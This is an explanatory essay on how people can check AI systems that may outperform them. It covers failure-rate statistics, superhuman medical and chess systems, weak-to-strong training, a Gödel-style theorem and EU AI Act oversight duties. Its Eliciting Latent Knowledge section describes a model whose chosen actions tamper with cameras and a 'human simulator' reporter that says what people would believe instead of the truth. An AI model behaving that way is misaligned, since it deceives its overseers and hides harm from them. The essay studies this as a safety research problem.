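Suppose an AI system judges 100 programs, and later tests show that it was right every time. If it fails at a rate *p*, and the cases are independent, the chance of 100 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. At a failure rate of 3%, this is just under 5%. A system with a higher failure rate would have a more than 95% chance of making at least one mistake in 100 cases. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 3%.

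That is a weak guarantee, because a system that fails in 1% of cases would still have a perfect record of this length 37% of the time. With more trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials. To show that a system fails less than once in a million uses, people would need about three million trials without a failure, which would take more than 8,000 years at one a day.

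The calculation also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases in which people will use the system. Go programs such as KataGo had excellent records until opponents led them into positions that rarely occur in ordinary games. If the engineer's system succeeded in trials on small programs, the 3% limit applies to small programs and may not apply to hers.

Some outcomes rarely appear in a track record. A serious grid failure may happen once in several decades, so a few years without one are little evidence of the software's reliability. Other results come too late to help, such as a drug's effects on the children of people who took it. Some failures are also irreversible. If a single mistake could wreck a region's power supply, it is too dangerous to find out by trial how often the system makes one.

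Acting on advice can also make it impossible to check. Fluri and colleagues point out that a prediction may influence the outcome it describes. If the system warns that the software is dangerous and the engineer replaces it, nobody will know whether the warning was right.

She may still be able to test smaller claims. The sixty pages might include predictions of how the software responds to losing one power line, and she could check hundreds of these on a simulator. But even if every prediction about a single fault were correct, the system could still be wrong about a rare combination of faults.

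### When better advice looks worse

People may also mistake a better answer for a worse one. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines grandmasters grading a chess program's moves from 1970 onwards. For decades their grades would have been a good guide to its strength. By the late 1990s, though, the moves grandmasters played weren't always the ones that won games. Games between chess programs can measure their strength instead, but most subjects have no such contest.

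Manheim applies this to a system that finds cancers no doctor can see. Suppose doctors find 50 cancers in 1,000 scans, and another 20 patients have cancers that doctors cannot yet see. A system that detects all 70 will appear to have raised 20 false alarms, while one that copies the doctors will get a perfect score. Doctors could correct the scores by checking a year later who had become ill, but Manheim thinks it unlikely that anybody would bother.

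The problem is worse with treatment. If doctors reject a system's prescription because it seems wrong, the patient never takes it and there is no result to check. A trial could randomly assign patients to the system's treatment or the doctor's, but someone would first have to approve treatments that doctors believed were harmful. Whoever had to approve them would have good reason to hesitate, because bad systems also make recommendations that doctors think are wrong, and probably do so more often than good ones.

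### What a system knows and what people would believe

Human mistakes matter even more when developers train a system on people's judgements. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe an AI model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. Developers use it to choose actions whose predicted results look good. Some of these actions may tamper with the cameras, so that everything looks fine during a catastrophe. The model then "knows" about the tampering, in the sense that its prediction depends on it, but the people watching the screen do not. The problem is how to get the model to report what it knows.

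The obvious approach is to train a reporter, a part of the system that answers questions, by rewarding answers that match a person's. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts two kinds of reporter, using the example of a diamond under guard. A *direct translator* reports what the model knows, while a *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the footage:

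| The diamond | The camera shows | A person says | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still there | The diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| Stolen | An empty case | "Stolen" | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| Stolen | A fake picture of the diamond | "Safe" | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

In the first two situations, both reporters give the same answer as the person, so training can't distinguish between them. In the last one, only the human simulator does. If the training examples include such cases, training will penalise the truthful answer.

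Consistency checks may not help either, because the human simulator's story about the safe diamond could be perfectly consistent. One strategy in *ELK prize results* is to reward reporters whose answers change with what is really happening, even when the footage stays the same. This would count against the human simulator, whose answers depend only on the footage. However, a reporter could also change its answers for irrelevant reasons, so it could earn the reward without telling the truth.

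### Strong students with weak teachers

A system that learns from imperfect judgements may still outperform its supervisors. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* occurs when a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers outperforms the weaker model. Researchers can study this now by using the weaker model in place of the human supervisor.

They measure success by the share of the gap between the two models that the training closes. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 90% of the time if it trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 80% after training on the teacher's answers, it has closed (80 − 60) ÷ (90 − 60), or two thirds, of the gap.

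In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns and colleagues, 2023), strong models consistently outperformed the weaker models that taught them, but ordinary training left them far from their full ability. When the researchers encouraged GPT-4 to stay confident in its own answers where they differed from the teacher's, it reached close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, with a teacher only at the level of the much older GPT-2. A strong model can outperform its teacher because it has already learned a great deal, so the teacher's answers may only need to show it which task to do.

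*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the main limits come from the weak model, which acts as the teacher, and from what the training rewards. The teacher should be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The stronger student shouldn't train for too long, or it will also learn the teacher's mistakes. Under certain assumptions, the student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. If the teacher's error is 0.20 and their disagreement is 0.05 on the same scale, the student's error is at most 0.15.

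Under those assumptions, disagreement is a sign of improvement. An engineer whose AI system disagrees with her can't assume that its judgment is better than hers. People's mistakes may also be easier to learn than a small model's, because people's errors often follow a pattern. If supervisors always say "safe" when somebody has faked the picture, a capable student can learn to say "safe" in those cases too. As with sandwiching, the experiments can reveal such failures only because somebody has the correct answers.

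### The limits of an accurate and trusted system

Suppose developers overcame all these difficulties and built a system that never made a mistake. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, prove that there would still be questions that people who trusted it could answer and it could not. Their theorem depends on strict definitions:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. It may decline to answer.
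- A group of people *trusts* the system if they all assume that it is accurate.
- It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

The theorem says that no system can have all three properties. The proof adapts methods that Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing used in the 1930s to find limits to proof and computation. In its simplest version, the AI system, A, always gives the same response to the same question and never runs forever, but its response may be that it doesn't know. Somebody writes a program, G, that works as follows:

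1. G asks A whether G always stops.
2. If A answers that it does, G runs forever.
3. If A gives any other answer, or declines to answer, G stops at once.

G runs forever if A answers that G always stops, and G stops if A answers that it doesn't always stop, so either answer would be wrong. An accurate system therefore has to give no answer, in which case G stops. Anyone who trusts A to be accurate can follow this reasoning and conclude that G always stops, but A can't give that answer without making it false.

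People have this advantage only because they assume that A is accurate. If A did answer that G always stops, G would run forever, and the people who had trusted A would be wrong too. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people reason better than machines. A second AI system could answer the question about G, but somebody could then write a similar program about the second system.

The theorem has little practical effect on most uses of AI. It guarantees only that some unanswerable questions exist, and the system could still answer a vast number of others. The example doesn't apply to the engineer's control software, which doesn't query an AI system about itself. The theorem also gives her no extra reason to doubt a "no" from her system, because it concerns questions that an accurate system must leave unanswered.

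It could matter more if people use an AI system to check programs that call the same system, which Panigrahy and Sharan consider plausible once systems have general-purpose abilities. They prove a similar result for whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also prove a version for systems whose stated probabilities only have to be within 25 percentage points of the truth, so allowing some error doesn't completely remove the problem. But the theorem doesn't rule out a system that is very nearly always right, and no track record could show that a system was better than that.

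### What the EU's AI Act asks of an overseer

The law doesn't demand certainty either. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
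- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require the overseer to understand the reasoning behind every output. She could learn about a system's capacities and limitations from its record, consistency checks and tests designed to make it fail. But her duties become harder as the system improves. If its best answers look as odd to her as its mistakes do, she can't easily tell an anomaly from an improvement. She would then discard some of its best advice if she overrode everything that looked odd, but would let its mistakes through if she never overrode anything.

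These requirements were due to apply to many high-risk systems from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and medical devices.

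The list of high-risk uses includes AI systems used as safety components in the supply of electricity. An AI system that only writes an argument about ordinary control software may not count as a safety component, and Article 14 would then not apply to the engineer's system.
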